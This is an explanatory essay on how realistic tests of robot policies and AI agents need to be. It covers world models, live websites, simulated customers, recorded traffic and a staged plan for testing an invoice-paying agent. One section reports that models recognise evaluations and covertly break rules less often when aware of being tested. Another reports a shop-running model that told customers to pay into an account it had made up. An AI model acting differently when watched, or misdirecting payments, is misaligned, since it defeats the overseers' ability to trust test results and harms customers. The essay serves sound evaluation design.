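Part of the difference may come from how researchers calculate the correlation. Suppose two policies succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 30% and 20% on a hard one. A test that predicts 80% and 90% on the easy task and 20% and 30% on the hard one ranks the policies wrongly on both. Yet the correlation across all four results is 0.95, because the test correctly predicts higher success rates on the easy task. Zhang and colleagues calculate the correlation within each task, which removes this effect. Random variation can't explain their low figures, since the correlation between two runs of the reference simulator was 0.942.

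The world model that best tracked success rates, with a correlation of 0.597, had a correlation of only 0.052 for the stage at which each policy failed. In one task, a policy usually failed while grasping a small block (66% of runs) and sometimes while placing one (16%). One world model's figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on it would have worked on placing instead of grasping.

World models also understated the effect of changes to the scene. The team chose 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply, and 95.2% of the models' predictions underestimated the change. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut success from 100% to zero, while four of the seven models predicted an improvement. The pairs are deliberately extreme, but a safety test needs to find such cases.

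The errors go in both directions, so a tester can't correct for them by lowering every score by a standard amount. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made the tasks easier than they were in reality. The models that *DreamTrue* improves on sometimes showed a robot completing a task after missing its grasp. But a comparison model in *PrimeSim* underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, even though its overall correlation was 0.91.

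### Which features mattered

| Feature changed | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|
| Robot stops at walls instead of sliding, and no movement error | Correlation up from 0.18 to 0.844 |
| Arm responds to commands like the real one | MMRV down from 0.070–0.100 to 0.031 |
| Background, drawer and robot all look real | MMRV down from 0.087 to 0.050 |
| World model also learns about the physical state | Correlation up from 0.602 to 0.885 |
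| World model learns what different actions lead to (*DreamTrue*) | Average error down from 12.9 to 7.1 points |

Most of these changes concern what happens after the robot acts, especially after it makes a mistake. If collisions or missed grasps have no consequences in a test, careless policies score as well as careful ones. Appearance matters when it changes a policy's decisions, as it did for Octo-Base.

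For the invoice agent, this suggests that a test payment service should handle a repeated payment the way the real service does, even if that means paying twice. The look of the bank's website hardly matters if the agent reaches the bank through a tool. This is an inference from evidence about robots, and there is less evidence about software agents.

### Live websites and copies

Tests of web agents use saved pages, working copies of a few sites, or the live web. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The best agent, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the tasks, and four of the six agents completed about 30%. Developers had recently reported success rates near 90% on an older benchmark, WebVoyager.

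WebVoyager also uses live sites, so the difference between artificial and real websites doesn't fully explain this. Its tasks were easier. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% of a sample from the new set. WebVoyager's automatic grader also agreed with people less often. So a test with live tools is still a poor predictor if its tasks are too easy or its grading is too generous.

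A paired comparison would run the same agents on the same tasks, both on a live site and on a copy made the same day. The results of Xue and colleagues are not a substitute for such a comparison, but they do show how quickly saved tasks go out of date. Of the 650 tasks the researchers sampled from an earlier collection, 47% were no longer valid or had outdated solutions. The researchers also left out sites that block automated visitors, so even their live test is cleaner than the web an agent would encounter in actual use.

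### Simulated and real customers

There is better evidence about simulated customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described at the start. The agent, running GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. The same agent did better when most general-purpose language models played the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

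The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while people often began with a vague request. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages as the customer were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. More capable models were not necessarily more realistic. Instructing one model to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more realistic but made it less like them overall.

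The participants' judgments also differed from the benchmark's scores. They judged 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some participants may not have noticed a wrong entry in the database, so their opinion isn't always the better measure.

The main experiment shows that simulated customers inflate the score, but it used only one agent, so it doesn't show whether they change the ranking of agents. The participants were also playing a role and had no money at stake. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a second study of the same benchmark, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

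### A simulated shop and a real one

In 2025 Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit on average, but some of its runs collapsed. Later that year Anthropic and Andon Labs let a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop lost money. The model let customers talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a time told people to pay into an account it had made up.

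The simulated customers responded to prices but did not bargain, so the original test could not have revealed how easily the agent gave discounts. This is a useful example of a feature missing from a test, but it isn't a paired comparison, because the models, products and tools all differed and there was only one real shop.

### Replaying recorded traffic

A company can also record the requests and tool replies from ordinary work and run a new agent on them without any of its actions reaching a customer. The recordings contain real errors at their real rates, including errors that occur together, and every agent tested gets the same errors.

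A recording contains replies only to the calls the old agent made. If that agent never looked up a supplier a second time, the recording has no reply to a second lookup, and the tester has to stop the run, invent a reply or query a copy of the database from the day of the recording. An agent that checks its inputs will more often make calls that aren't in the recording, so counting missing replies as failures penalises the careful agent. Replay therefore works best for the first decision in a task, or for tools that only read from a database that the company can restore.

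### When a model recognises a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models and people to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Both did better on agent transcripts than on ordinary chats.

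Agents can behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that models covertly broke rules less often when they were aware of being tested. Those experiments concerned deliberate rule-breaking, so they don't show that an agent would check an account number more carefully in a test, but it is reasonable to worry that it would. An absurd value planted in a tool's reply could reveal the test and prompt checks that the agent would skip in real use.

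A second purpose of realism for these agents is therefore to remove clues that they are being tested. A tester can use real suppliers' layouts, plant errors that text recognition actually makes, and include enough error-free invoices that a fault isn't expected. The tester can also compare how often the agent checks its inputs in the test and in ordinary use. A large difference on similar invoices would suggest that the test is changing the agent's behaviour.

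### Repeatability, cost and harm

The real runs in the experiment by Kadian and colleagues took 40.5 hours, with a person watching for safety. The simulated runs took less than a minute. A tester can therefore repeat simulated runs many times, which is often more useful than realism when two systems perform similarly.

Testing software live costs less than testing robots, but it can still be expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists costs of $171 to $1,610 for one pass through Online-Mind2Web. With Claude Sonnet 4, one harness cost $246 and completed 36.7% of tasks, while another cost $1,577 and completed 40.0%. Running the second harness eight times to measure consistency would cost about $12,600, and the websites might change between runs.

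Some situations are too dangerous to test in the real world first. In Google DeepMind's world model, a simulated robot told to quickly grab a red block moved its gripper into a person's hand, and another closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The researchers then reproduced both failures on a real robot with props. A world model used this way only has to turn up cases to check, so it can be useful even if the success rates it predicts are wrong.

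Realistic consequences also affect how testers should score results. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the rare disasters of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. A test of an invoice agent should report the money sent to wrong accounts separately from the share of invoices the agent handled correctly.

### What laws and standards require

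Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. This seems to cover a tool that returns a false record. The article mentions backup plans and other forms of redundancy as ways to achieve resilience, but it doesn't prescribe a fault-injection test or an acceptable failure rate. An agent that only pays supplier invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

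Under the EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated driving systems, a manufacturer that relies on virtual tests must show that its simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their software is correct, whether staff can use them properly and whether they suit the purpose. The regulation also requires the driving system to detect and respond to failures. A simulator that gives the planner only true positions might pass an accuracy check on vehicle motion but still be unsuitable for testing perception failures.

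The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for organisations to demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment and to document how far the results generalise. A company that followed it could hardly rely on a clean test alone, but the framework does not specify how similar the conditions must be.

Older industries have stricter rules. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US requirement to test aircraft sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. They also cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. None of the three AI documents above gives a comparable figure.

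### A sequence of tests for the invoice agent

Each kind of test leaves something out, so a company can run several in order of cost and risk and compare each result with the previous one.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | Mistakes in the agent's own decisions | Every upstream error |
| Injected faults, at measured rates | Which kinds of error the agent misses, and roughly what they cost | Faults nobody thought of, and errors that occur together |
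| Recorded real inputs | The effect of the company's actual mix of errors | Replies to actions that nobody took at the time |
| Limited live trial | How suppliers, employees and the bank respond | Rare failures |

Suppose the agent handles 95% of invoices correctly from error-free text, and the company considers this good enough to continue.

Next, the company measures its error rates. An employee compares 1,000 scanned invoices with the text recognition output and finds a misread in an important field on 6% of them. The tester then plants similar misreads. At the measured rate, a test with 1,000 invoices would contain only about 60 faulty ones, which is too few to compare different kinds of misread. If the agent handles each invoice as a separate task, the tester can put a misread in every invoice and use the measured rate to weight the results afterwards. If the agent works through a long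 batch in one session, constant misreads might make it suspicious, so the error rate also has to be realistic.

If the agent handles 40% of the faulty invoices correctly, the forecast for real scans is

0.94 × 95% + 0.06 × 40% = 91.7%

The company now runs the agent on the 1,000 recorded scans, with a restored copy of the supplier database and a payment service that moves no money. Suppose it gets 87% right, almost five points below the forecast. That difference is too large to be chance, so the injected faults must have missed something. The real misreads may be harder to notice, or the database may be out of date for the same suppliers whose invoices scan badly. The tester can read the failed cases, add the missing kind of fault to the earlier test and see whether the forecast improves.

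In the live trial, the agent prepares payments and an employee approves each one, with a limit on the amount. The employee should check each payment against the paper invoice, since the text on the screen may contain the same misreading. This stage can reveal problems that no recording contains, such as a supplier who resends an invoice because the payment came late, or an employee who starts approving payments without checking them.

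A short live trial gives little evidence about rare errors. If the agent prepares 300 payments and none is wrong, the true error rate could still be about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, the company would need about 30,000 payments without an error. It can check that many only by continuing to check payments after the agent is in use. If it also saves the scans and tool replies, it can use them to test the next version.
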